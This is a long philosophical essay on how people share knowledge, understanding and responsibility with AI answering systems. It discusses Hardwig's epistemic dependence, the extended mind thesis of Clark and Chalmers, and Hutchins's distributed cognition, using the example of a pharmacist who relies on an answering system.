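# Sharing knowledge, understanding and responsibility between people and machines that answer questions

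## Knowing, understanding and answering for a claim

People take most of their beliefs from other people, and from the books, instruments and institutions that other people maintain. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when a person relies on others for the reasons that support a belief. Since late 2022, a growing number of people have also relied on answering systems, which are AI systems that reply to questions in ordinary language. Today these systems usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce fitting text of its own. Both the theory of knowledge and ethics are concerned with how much of the work of knowing such a system can take over, and what stays with its users. Hospitals and schools now face this question in practice.

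Isaac Asimov's short story *All the Troubles of the World* (1958) presents an extreme case of this idea. A computer called Multivac holds detailed records on every person on Earth. The authorities consult it on economic and political problems, and the police use its forecasts to prevent crimes. The politician in charge hopes to be the first in his post to finish a term without a murder anywhere, and officials want Multivac to predict disease too. Then Multivac forecasts a murder, and everything the officials do to prevent it makes it more likely. The intended victim is Multivac itself. When an official later asks what it wants, Multivac says it wants to die. It has sent a boy, one instruction at a time, to close the lever that would disable it. The officials release him because he only did what the machine told him to do.

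Asimov gives one machine at least three tasks that are easy to separate: holding true information, understanding it, and answering for it. Understanding information means grasping why it is so or how its parts fit together. Answering for it means being the one to whom others may turn for reasons, and for redress if the claim was false. A telephone directory holds thousands of true numbers without understanding any of them. A retired engineer may understand perfectly why a certain bridge cracks in winter and have no duty to explain it to anyone. A newspaper editor answers for a report on particle physics that she could not explain to a friend. A machine might therefore do one of these tasks well and another not at all, so proof that it holds true information does not show whether it understands that information or can answer for it.

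### What the words mean

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) uses the standard analysis of knowledge, in which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reasons for believing it. A commuter who has read the timetable knows that the last train leaves at 23:40. Her friend, who guessed the same time, has a true belief but not knowledge. The timetable doesn't know when the train leaves, because paper has no beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether an answering system has beliefs, so it is safer to assume at first only that it holds information or can produce it on demand.

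Much of what people know comes from testimony, which in philosophy means telling someone that something is so, in any form, as a source of their belief. A neighbour mentions that the library closes early on Saturdays, and now two people know it. Allan Hazlett points out in *Understanding and Testimony* that the hearer has to grasp the statement, which can be hard when an expert is talking. She also has to work out what the speaker meant by it and judge whether the speaker is likely to be right and honest. Philosophers disagree about how demanding this judgment must be. Some ask only that she stay alert to signs of error or deceit, while others want her to have positive grounds for trust before she believes. An answering system gives few such signs, because it has no face to read and its wrong replies tend to come in the same even prose as its right ones.

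Understanding requires more than a true belief with good reasons behind it. Hazlett discusses someone who knows that a house burned down because of faulty wiring but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Several philosophers would say that this person knows the cause but doesn't understand why the house burned down, because understanding requires a grasp of how the cause brings about the effect. Hazlett doubts that people separate the two so neatly in ordinary speech. The person might just as naturally claim to understand why the house burned down, citing the wiring, while admitting that how the fire started remains a mystery. That seems fair as a remark about words, but an electrician, unlike this person, could say which other houses on the street are at risk. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of understanding, and they disagree about whether one person can give it to another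 simply by telling them something, as the neighbour did with the library's hours.

Epistemic agency is the capacity to form, question and revise beliefs, one's own or a community's, in pursuit of a goal. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, follow the philosophers Gunn and Lynch in separating a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, the change happens inside the agent, as when a man who has always believed that cold weather causes colds wonders what his evidence is and reconsiders. In the broad sense, the agent changes something that other people share, as when a birdwatcher corrects an encyclopedia entry. Marchal and colleagues grant that scholars still dispute whether AI systems have agency in the narrow sense, since some deny that these systems have justified beliefs or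 mean anything by what they produce. They set this dispute aside and call a system an epistemic agent if it pursues epistemic goals, such as finding something out, without sustained human input, and actively shapes the information around it. This definition by effects suits people whose concern is safety, but it leaves open whether the system itself takes anything to be true.

Responsibility concerns a person's standing towards others. If someone is responsible for a claim or a decision, others may properly ask for her reasons, and may blame her or expect her to put things right if those reasons were bad. A baker who tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts takes on this responsibility. If the customer falls ill, the baker may be able to point to the label on the supplier's flour as a good excuse. That may move some of the blame to the supplier, since responsibility comes in several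 kinds, which can fall on different people. But the baker still has to give the excuse herself, because a label cannot answer for a claim.

### How people already share the burden

Hardwig argues that people depend on others for knowledge out of necessity, because nobody can check everything they are told and it would be irrational to try. He believes, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he has no evidence for either. With enough time he could get evidence for some of his beliefs, but not for all of them, and his losing struggle with freshman calculus makes him suspect that relativity would stay beyond him. He does have good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for these beliefs. In the same way, a layman believes an expert because he has grounds to think the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry.

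Hardwig holds that a reason of this sort is not evidence for the claim itself. The case that smoking causes cancer is no stronger after a layman learns that oncologists have made it. So a chain of people who trust one another is sound only if it ends in someone who has the evidence. Many readers will object that an expert's word is evidence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Hardwig foresees this objection and replies that most of his argument needs only the weaker premise that the layman's reasons depend on the expert's, which is hard to deny.

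Hardwig argues that someone who always followed Kant's advice to think for oneself would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts, however responsible that advice seems. A patient can check on a cardiologist, but only by asking other doctors, which makes him depend on more experts. A layman may still refuse to defer if he has reason to think that the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues, and he may have to suspend judgement where the best experts disagree.

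Experts are laymen in much of their own field. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper, three and a half pages long, with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 relevant events, and one of those groups, which handled about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on it. Many of the authors could not have said how a given number in the paper was produced. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither theorists nor experimentalists could have built the apparatus. So nobody could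 vouch for the whole paper. Hardwig admits that the case is extreme, but it is not very extreme for particle physics. Only five of the 42 articles in that field that *Physical Review Letters* published over three months of 1983 had a single author.

He reduces such work to a chain of five people. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*. C knows that A knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*. D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. E knows only that D knows *p*. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for *p*, so does anybody know it? One could say no, but then most of modern science would not count as knowledge. One could say that D and E know it vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or one could say that the community of five knows *p* although no member does. Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers, but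 he suspects that the community answer is easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence and understand the claim. The choice matters for machines. If vicarious knowledge is possible, a person might know through an answering system what she would otherwise know through a scientist. If communities are the real knowers, someone has to decide whether a machine can belong to one.

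Hardwig offered an argument and one vivid case. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009), the economist Benjamin Jones found signs of the same pressure across the whole American patent record. Newton said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one has to climb onto those shoulders first, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows. Inventors can respond by studying for longer, or by mastering a narrower field and relying on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor worked on it with him, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn the design into a working chip because neither of them really knew how.

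Jones found that the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 in the 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The average rose in all 36 technological categories. The age at which people first invented something rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, from which Jones infers that specialisation grew by about 6% per decade.

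The age figure is the weakest of these. Patents don't list dates of birth, so Jones matched names and postcodes against a public website. He found ages for about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors, and those 56,000 were not a random sample. Trends over time also don't establish a cause, since teams might grow because travel and telephone calls get cheaper. His comparison between fields is better evidence. Patents that build on a larger tree of earlier patents have larger teams, and lone inventors in those areas work outside their field less often. Drug patents average 2.91 inventors, and amusement device patents average 1.41. Age at first invention is about 29 in almost every field. Jones's explanation is that people choose between careers, and a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income would lose recruits, so people in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead.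 On this account, the knowledge needed for invention was outgrowing what one person could learn well before chatbots existed.

### Answering systems in late 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to figures from a company briefing on 2 December reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Three years earlier it had 100 million weekly users, according to the OpenAI announcements listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The models behind such services are strong but uneven. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, though TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) warns that this figure is Anthropic's own. *Humanity’s First Exam*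 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across closely related versions of a question. Most of the remaining errors, 73%, involved reading images, so the models are more reliable on typed questions. Models recall facts less reliably than their fluent replies suggest. The best model in early November scored 54 on an index of recall and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) that runs from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

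### The pharmacist's question

A pharmacist is filling a prescription for a patient who already takes another medicine. She has not seen this combination before, so she asks an answering system whether she may give the two drugs together. It correctly answers "no", so she withholds the new drug and rings the doctor. Suppose the combination is dangerous because one drug blocks the liver enzyme that clears the other, which then builds up to a poisonous level.

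The pharmacist believes something true, but whether she knows it depends on her reasons, which do not quite fit Hardwig's pattern. He asks for grounds to think that the source has carried out the necessary inquiry. Here chemists and clinicians, rather than the system, ran the trials, and their reports reached the system along with a great deal else. The pharmacist cannot tell whose work she is relying on. Her evidence is the system's record of good replies, from her own experience or from published results, so her trust is perhaps closer to trust in a thermometer than in a colleague. That may well be enough for knowledge, though less clearly so if a slightly different wording of her question would have brought a different reply, which is the weakness that Kelly and colleagues measured.

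The one-word reply didn't mention the enzyme. When she acts, the pharmacist is in the same position as the person who had heard about the faulty wiring. Her training differs, and she could probably follow the explanation within a minute if she asked for it, though the patient might not. The researchers who traced the interaction understand it, or understood it when they were alive. Philosophers disagree about whether the system understands it, and the correct "no" is poor evidence either way, because a printed table of interactions would have given the same answer.

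Suppose the system wrongly replies "yes". The pharmacist hands over both drugs and the patient ends up in hospital. Like Asimov's boy, she did what the machine told her, but few people would excuse her for that alone, since she holds a licence and checking prescriptions is her job. She can say that the system had been right every time before. The family may then turn to the pharmacy chain that installed the system and told its staff to use it, or to the company that built it, and either can blame the other or the pharmacist. If the family types its complaint into the system, it will very likely get an apology, but that may not mean anyone has answered for the mistake.

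## The view that a machine can be part of its user's mind

The pharmacist's case assumed two separate parties, a person who asks and a system that replies. Some philosophers would question whether they are separate. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that things outside the body, such as notebooks and pocket calculators, can literally be parts of a person's mind, a view now called the extended mind thesis. If the thesis also holds for answering systems, the reply on the pharmacist's screen may not be testimony at all, but something closer to a memory.

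### Tetris and Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to fit falling shapes into slots. She can give a shape a quarter turn in her imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or by pressing a button, which takes about 300, including the time to select it. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these figures, found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. They expect readers to count the implant's rotation of the shape as part of her thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the computer's rotation differently. The computer's location outside the skull can't justify treating it differently, because the dispute is about whether the skull matters.

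This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the parity principle, under which part of the world is part of the thinking when it works in a way that people would readily call thinking if it went on in the head. One weakness is that the principle requires treating similar cases alike but doesn't settle how to treat them. Someone who is sure that pressing a button isn't thinking can therefore conclude that the implant's rotation isn't thinking either.

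The first part of Clark and Chalmers's argument concerns processes. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the second part more contentious, because in it they claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

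Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, since people don't lose their beliefs whenever they stop thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. They reject the alternative view, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds a step to every explanation of what he does, and the step explains nothing, since the notebook is always there. They also imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, although he differs from Otto only in what is written in his notebook.

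Clark and Chalmers think that writing within reach counts as a belief only in some cases. They name four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant. He can easily get the information in it. He automatically accepts what he reads there. And he consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They consider the first three features crucial but leave the fourth open, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memory. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly it involves a belief. In 1998 they expected the Internet to lack several of them, except for people who were unusually trusting, skilled with computers and reliant on them.

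### An answering system in place of the notebook

Whether someone uses an answering system as constantly as Otto uses his notebook depends on the person and the task. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite Pew Research Center figures in which 31% of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. Most of these people presumably still answer many questions from memory or say that they don't know. Clark and Chalmers take such behaviour as a sign that an outside source is less clearly part of someone's beliefs. People can rely on a system much more heavily within a single domain. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who always has an AI navigation app on and would have almost no navigation skills without it. A pharmacist who put every prescription through an answering system would rely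 on it to a similar degree, though only for prescriptions.

Having a phone may not be enough to meet the second condition, easy access. Otto's entry exists before he looks for it, whereas a language model usually has no such entry to find. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) explain in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that the model produces its reply piece by piece, with an algorithm picking one of the more probable next pieces each time. Rewording a question can therefore change the answer, as Kelly and colleagues found. Clark and Chalmers discuss a museum-goer called Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her mind. They are happy to say that she has a belief about the address, but they would hesitate if she had to struggle to recall it and got mixed results. A person using an answering system does not have to struggle but still gets mixed results.

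People can accept a language model's replies automatically, but they shouldn't. Margondai and colleagues point out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, whereas language models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. Much of their evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025, but even the best recall scores of late 2026 leave plenty of room for invented facts. They conclude that a well-used model fails the third condition, because a sensible user weighs what it produces. The extended mind thesis would then oddly imply that a careless user has a larger mind than a careful one. A defender can answer that people are careless with their memories too, and that a false memory is still part of the mind. That seems right, but then the fact that a system has become part of somebody's mind is no reason to recommend it.

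The notebook and the answering system differ most on the condition of past endorsement. Otto wrote down every line himself. The pharmacist had never considered this combination of drugs, so the "no" on her screen can't record something she once accepted. Clark and Chalmers are willing to consider dropping this condition, but doing so causes a much bigger problem for an answering system than for a notebook. Someone who always asked the system and always trusted it would then already believe its answers to questions she had never thought of, on Norwegian tax law or the diet of eels. If the condition is kept, hardly any of the system's output counts as her belief until she has read and accepted a reply, and by then she believes it in the ordinary way, in her head.

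All four conditions concern beliefs, though, and an answering system could fail them and still be part of someone's thinking, as the Tetris button is. Clark and Chalmers count a Scrabble player's shuffling of her tiles as part of her thought. A historian who spends an hour trying out an argument on an answering system, objecting to its replies and reworking her questions, is arguably doing something similar.

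### Clark on generative AI

Clark (2025) has since applied the thesis to generative AI, which produces text, images or other material, in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He holds that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems, which fluidly take in resources from outside the body. He thinks recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, the pharmacist isn't giving up a purely biological way of thinking, because nobody who can read and write has one. This is a good answer to people who object to any outside help, but it doesn't settle whether a particular kind of help is any good.

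Clark says this requires "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as a set of critical practices that ensure the thinking people delegate improves their own thinking rather than degrading it. The paper also contrasts several ways of using AI in research. Someone who uses it to convert a unit or fetch a reference keeps the intellectual judgement. Someone who has it summarise the literature skips the reading and comparing, and someone who lets it decide which questions matter and what to conclude hands over nearly everything.

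This sort of hygiene seems to conflict with the third condition, since Otto accepts what is in his notebook automatically, while a user who practises hygiene is on her guard. Perhaps the two are compatible if the user takes most of the care beforehand. A woman who knows she is bad with names writes them down, but doesn't therefore doubt her memory for faces. Similarly, a user might learn where an answering system tends to fail and be less guarded elsewhere. She would have to learn this again whenever the company replaced the model.

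Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe Digital Andy, a language model system they built to answer questions about the extended mind from Clark's own works. They used retrieval-augmented generation rather than retraining the model. The system searches an outside store of documents and passes what it finds to the model, which writes the reply. The store works as an external memory, which raises the question of whether Digital Andy is itself an extended cognitive system, with a machine in Otto's place. Clark had earlier argued that human thinking stays centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the field, challenges this and suggests that a machine could be at the centre, with people as its extensions.

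The store matters more than the model to whether the system could be part of a user's mind. If the store held her own notes and letters, the system would draw on things she had once accepted, and the fourth condition would be less of an obstacle. The model could still misreport her notes, a risk she wouldn't face with a paper notebook. Digital Andy demonstrates a technique and supports its other claims by analogy, so it doesn't prove that anything in such an arrangement thinks.

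Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo believe the notebook is the wrong comparison for generative AI. Early work on the extended mind mostly discussed memory, where a good aid stays as its owner left it. Generative AI makes purposeful changes of its own. They compare it to clay that shapes itself in anticipation of the potter's movements, drawing on the whole history of pottery and on her own earlier pots. They call such creative work "midtended" because it lies between what a person intends from within and what she extends into the world.

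Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo open with the example of a speaker at a conference who wants to describe the writing of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse". She uses it, and it expresses an opinion she really held. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect AI to make more and more such suggestions, and they would count them as part of the speaker's own intentional creative process. On this account she endorses the word when it arrives, which suits generative AI better than Clark and Chalmers's requirement that she have endorsed it in the past. But it can be hard for a speaker to tell whether she wanted a suggested word or just settled for it. When Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave ChatGPT the beginning of the sentence about Deleuze, it suggested "dense and abstract for some readers", a milder opinion that a tired speaker might well have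 accepted instead.

Midtended cognition also covers a limited range of cases. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place it between conversation, in which partners exchange complete utterances, and the tiny processes inside a brain that nobody is aware of. A writer whose software suggests the next few words as she types may fall within this range. The pharmacist types a whole question and reads a finished reply, so that exchange counts as conversation.

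### A part of the mind, or a support for it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two of the best-known critics of the thesis, think it confuses what causes thinking with what thinking consists of. A pencil helps a mathematician to add without doing any mathematics itself. They joke that if someone asks why the pencil thought that two and two make four, Clark has to answer that it was connected to a mathematician. Clark replies in his book *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) that a connection alone was never enough, since the object also has to play the right role in guiding thought and action. He adds that it would sound just as foolish to say that a piece of the brain thinks on its own.

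The reply deals with the pencil example, but it needs an account of which roles are the right ones. One popular test requires a mental state to have a meaning of its own. Ink on paper fails this test because it has meaning only through people's agreement to read it in a certain way. In a doctoral thesis on the extended mind, O'Regan argues that the test cannot settle whether tools are parts of thinking or only enable it, and that the debate has stagnated as a result. The test is even harder to apply to language models, because there is dispute over whether they mean anything by what they produce.

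Robert Rupert defends a rival view, embedded cognition, which treats tools as scaffolding. People may depend on them heavily, but the thinking itself goes on inside the person. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* says the two views disagree about a single claim, that some of what people used to call the environment is literally part of the mind. Supporters of embedded cognition can therefore accept every fact about how often Otto consults his notebook and how lost he would be without it.

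Both sides can appeal to simplicity. The embedded view keeps the familiar idea of a mind and treats the notebook as one more cause of what Otto does. Clark and Chalmers reply that their explanations are a step shorter. They can leave the notebook out because it is a constant in Otto's life, just as nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. But an answering system's replies can vary. Suppose the pharmacist withholds a drug on Monday and hands over the same drug on Tuesday. She may have worded her question differently, or the company may have changed the model overnight, and an explanation that mentioned only her beliefs would miss both possibilities. The step that could be left out for Otto is needed here, which favours the embedded view, at least for answering systems in their present form.

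Another common objection is that the thesis would let the mind grow without limit. If Otto's mind includes a notebook, it seems arbitrary to exclude the public library or the whole of the Internet. The best reply is the four conditions. In 1998 they excluded the Internet fairly clearly, because few people could search it easily or trusted what they found there. Phones and answering systems have since made access easy, and fluent replies encourage trust. Requiring past endorsement would still limit the mind's growth, but this is the condition Clark and Chalmers were unsure about. Defenders of the thesis who want to keep the mind to a reasonable size probably have to insist on it.

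Some of this dispute may be about words. Clark and Chalmers recommend using "belief" in a wider sense because they think it explains more, but they don't claim that this is the standard use. Telakivi and colleagues observe that one can often describe the same device either as a cause of someone's thinking or as a part of it, and that studying the mechanism more closely doesn't show which description is correct.

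### From extended thinking to extended knowledge

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. A DeepMind employee had easy access to AlphaGo during the match and placed the stones where it recommended. Few people would say that he had become a better player than Lee, and the winning moves were not his achievement.

Duncan Pritchard similarly holds that a true belief is knowledge only if the person deserves a significant share of the credit for getting it right. A tool can therefore help her to know something only if she has integrated it into her cognitive character, roughly the set of abilities and habits with which she forms her beliefs. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, draw on Pritchard and John Greco to explain what this integration requires. She must be able to notice when her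 way of forming beliefs stops being reliable, but she doesn't have to check it every time. People normally trust their eyes without a thought, yet someone who glimpses a lion in a dark city street dismisses it at once because she knows that there are no lions there.

A tool might in principle become part of someone's thinking without meeting this standard. Orestis Palermos argues that the conditions are the same for both, but Naeem and Hauser agree with J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup that they differ. The distinction is needed to describe a careless user, whose mind might extend into an answering system without her gaining any knowledge from it.

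Naeem and Hauser developed their account in reply to the philosopher Michael Wheeler. When people become fluent with a tool, they stop noticing it, as a master carpenter stops noticing a hammer. Wheeler fears that fluent users of AI will adopt its errors without realising it, including strange ones, such as an image system's failure to recognise an obvious car. He suggests designing AI systems so that they stay noticeable and never become extensions of their users.

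To show that this goes too far, Naeem and Hauser imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of its wearer. Amna has an early version that stays silent at closed doors. At first she has to pay constant attention, but she gradually learns to rely on the device when it speaks and to conclude nothing from its silence. Eventually she does this without effort, and so uses an unreliable device in a reliable way. Saira, who is blind, has a later version and no longer notices it at all. When it develops a fault and begins to miss tables, she realises that it has failed because she hears nothing in her own kitchen, where she knows there is a table. So even a fluent user can notice a failure, and Naeem and Hauser recommend designs that make this more likely.

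Uncritical reliance can therefore satisfy Pritchard's requirement if the user merely doesn't check each reply, but not if nothing would make her doubt the system. Saira caught the fault because she already knew about the table, whereas people mostly ask answering systems about things they don't know. If the system cleared two drugs that the pharmacist knew to be dangerous together, she would look again. With a combination that is new to her, she would have no such knowledge to alert her. Naeem and Hauser grant that rare or apparently random faults, such as missing one table in a hundred, are hard for a user to learn. This suggests that beginners, who would gain most from extended knowledge, will find it harder to acquire than people who already know a good deal about the subject.

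Closer coupling between user and machine would not fix this. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, want designers to treat AI as part of the user's self, and expect safety to come from mutual regulation between the two rather than from outside control of the machine. They also warn against cognitive surrender, by which they mean handing over authority without reflection. One measure of coupling they propose is how much information the user's decisions share with the system's over repeated use, but a user who copied every reply would score very highly on it. They also suggest measuring how far the user's conclusions depart from the system's suggestions, but a beginner might depart from them in the wrong places.

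### Whose mistake it is

If the answering system is part of the pharmacist's mind, its wrong "yes" seems to be her own mistake, as if she had misremembered. Some writers on AI are willing to treat errors as shared in this way. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), for instance, uses the case of Otto to introduce an account of "AI psychosis" as delusions distributed across a person and a system. But explaining where an error formed doesn't by itself settle who is to blame for it.

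Telakivi and colleagues look at blame more directly by asking what happens to a person's moral agency when she uses an AI extender, an AI device that carries out a substantial part of her thinking without being an independent agent. They adopt a definition on which someone is a moral agent if she can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on the result. They then imagine six people with mostly hypothetical devices.

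Three of the six gain something from their devices. Mari has severe borderline personality disorder, and a shirt that helps her control her impulses lets her choose freely where she could not before. Riku often fails to notice that he has upset someone until he starts wearing a helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices. Lisa, who is depressed, knows what she ought to do, and a pump that lifts her mood gives her the drive to do it. Each device removes an excuse, so others can now hold the wearer responsible for more than before.

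The other three start as moral agents and become less so. Reko lets an app plan his days until he no longer feels in charge of his choices. Jari's memory enhancer gives him vivid memories of events that never happened, much as a language model generates made-up facts, and he starts to base moral decisions on them. Sari leaves hard moral decisions to a device and loses her motivation to do right. Telakivi and colleagues think it would be unfair to judge these people as before, but they add that it matters whether someone chose to use the device and knew the risks. The pharmacist with the wrong "yes" is most like Jari, except that she has a professional duty to check.

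Telakivi and colleagues acknowledge an awkward asymmetry in their view. They count Riku's helmet as part of the agent, but treat Jari's enhancer as something outside him that interferes with his agency. Their reason is that whatever makes someone a moral agent belongs to the agent, and the enhancer does the opposite. This seems to make a device part of its owner only while it works well, which can look too convenient, but people reason in the same way about what is inside the skull. Telakivi and colleagues also describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates during attacks of anxiety. His coach puts this down to the condition rather than to Ilari, even though the condition is in Ilari's own head. So people are not to blame for every fault in their own minds, and they can be responsible for things outside them, as the baker who sold the cake was for the label.

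The extended mind thesis therefore settles much less about blame than it first seems to. Telakivi and colleagues cite Robert Clowes, Paul Smart and Richard Heersmink for a similar conclusion, that the largest open questions about responsibility stay the same whether AI extenders are parts of people or only influence them. The family will want to know if the pharmacist should have checked, whether or not the system is part of her mind. If it is, her error resembles a lapse of memory, and a pharmacist who trusts her memory of a dangerous combination has to explain why she didn't look it up. If the system is a separate source, she has to explain why she trusted it.

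*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) similarly concludes that people who outsource intellectual work in research to AI enhancements remain as responsible as before for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the group that designed the enhancement. People don't share responsibility for ordinary lapses of memory with a manufacturer. A company that builds part of someone's mind and can alter it at any time also has a power over that person that the maker of Otto's notebook never had over Otto.

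The thesis may matter more for what other people owe the user. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could in some cases be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If an answering system is part of its users' minds, a company that replaces the model overnight has changed how they think, as well as changing its product, and should at least have asked them first.

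## The view that knowledge belongs to the whole network

The extended mind thesis is about how far one person's mind reaches. Researchers in distributed cognition instead study thinking as the work of a whole system of people and tools. If such a system can think, perhaps it can also know things. A machine that answers questions could then contribute to what a hospital or a scientific field knows without being part of anyone's mind.

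The field's classic study is *Cognition in the Wild*, in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) describes how a navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship works out the ship's position. He went aboard to study how individuals think in their natural surroundings, and realised only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking was spread across the team.

### How a crew finds its position

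One person can navigate a ship in open water. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that the calculations can become too much for one person when the ship enters or leaves port, so a team shares them. A sailor on one side of the ship points an alidade, a telescopic sight, at a landmark such as a lighthouse. He reads its bearing, a three-digit direction, and telephones it to the pilothouse, where someone logs it. The plotter sets the same direction on a hoey, a ruler-like device, and draws a line through the lighthouse on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on that line. Bearings to two other landmarks give two more lines, and the ship is where the three lines cross. The team repeats the process a few minutes later.

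The direction of the lighthouse is first the angle of a sight, then three spoken digits, then three written digits and finally a pencil line. Hutchins regards this passage from one medium to the next as a computation that the team and its instruments perform together. The sailor at the sight takes the bearings and leaves the plotter to work out the position. Hutchins concludes that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from their members' abilities, because these properties depend on how the group organises its work.

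The way the team handles mistakes is one such property. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, yet the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. Two lines on the chart are enough to give a position, but the plotter always draws three, which helps reveal mistakes. The lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle larger. Sailors also take bearings before they are promoted to plotting, so someone who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for mistakes.

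The arrangement is weakest at the sights, where sailors often act as "meter readers" who pass on three digits without picturing the direction, and so miss errors they could otherwise recognise. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing them the full compass circle instead of a small part of it, to remind them what the number means.

### Whether the system knows anything

Once the plotter has finished, he knows, in the ordinary sense, where the ship is. The ship example therefore doesn't show that a group can know something that none of its members knows. Large experiments are a better example. None of Hardwig's particle physicists could individually vouch for their paper, which had 99 authors, and later collaborations had many hundreds. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied such collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). She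 argues that the experiment largely replaces the individual physicist as the one who knows, through the constant meetings and reports in which its members tell one another what the detector and the analysis are doing.

The philosopher Alexander Bird goes further in *Social Knowing* (2010), with a case in which no living person has the knowledge. Dr N. publishes a discovery in a field that attracts little interest. Some years later he has died, and everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then Professor O. finds it in an index and uses it in her own work. Bird holds that the discovery was part of scientific knowledge the whole time, because it stayed in the journals, where anyone who needed it could find it. Similarly, Inga still knew the museum's address while she was thinking about something else. For records to count as a society's knowledge, Bird requires that the society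 have ways of filtering out falsehoods, such as peer review, and be able to use the results in further inquiry or action.

Someone could reply that in the years between, nobody knew about the discovery, and the journals only preserved the means of finding out. The philosopher Ronald Giere takes a position of this kind, although he is enthusiastic about distributed cognition. His *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* applies Hutchins's approach to a particle accelerator at Indiana University. He thinks it is a mistake to ask who gathers the data there, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and people gather them jointly. The accelerator runs on electricity from coal mined in the western United States, but he leaves the mines out of the system because they make no scientifically relevant difference to the results. By the same test, the company that trains and adjusts an answering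 system would be part of the system that produces its answers, but the power station would not.

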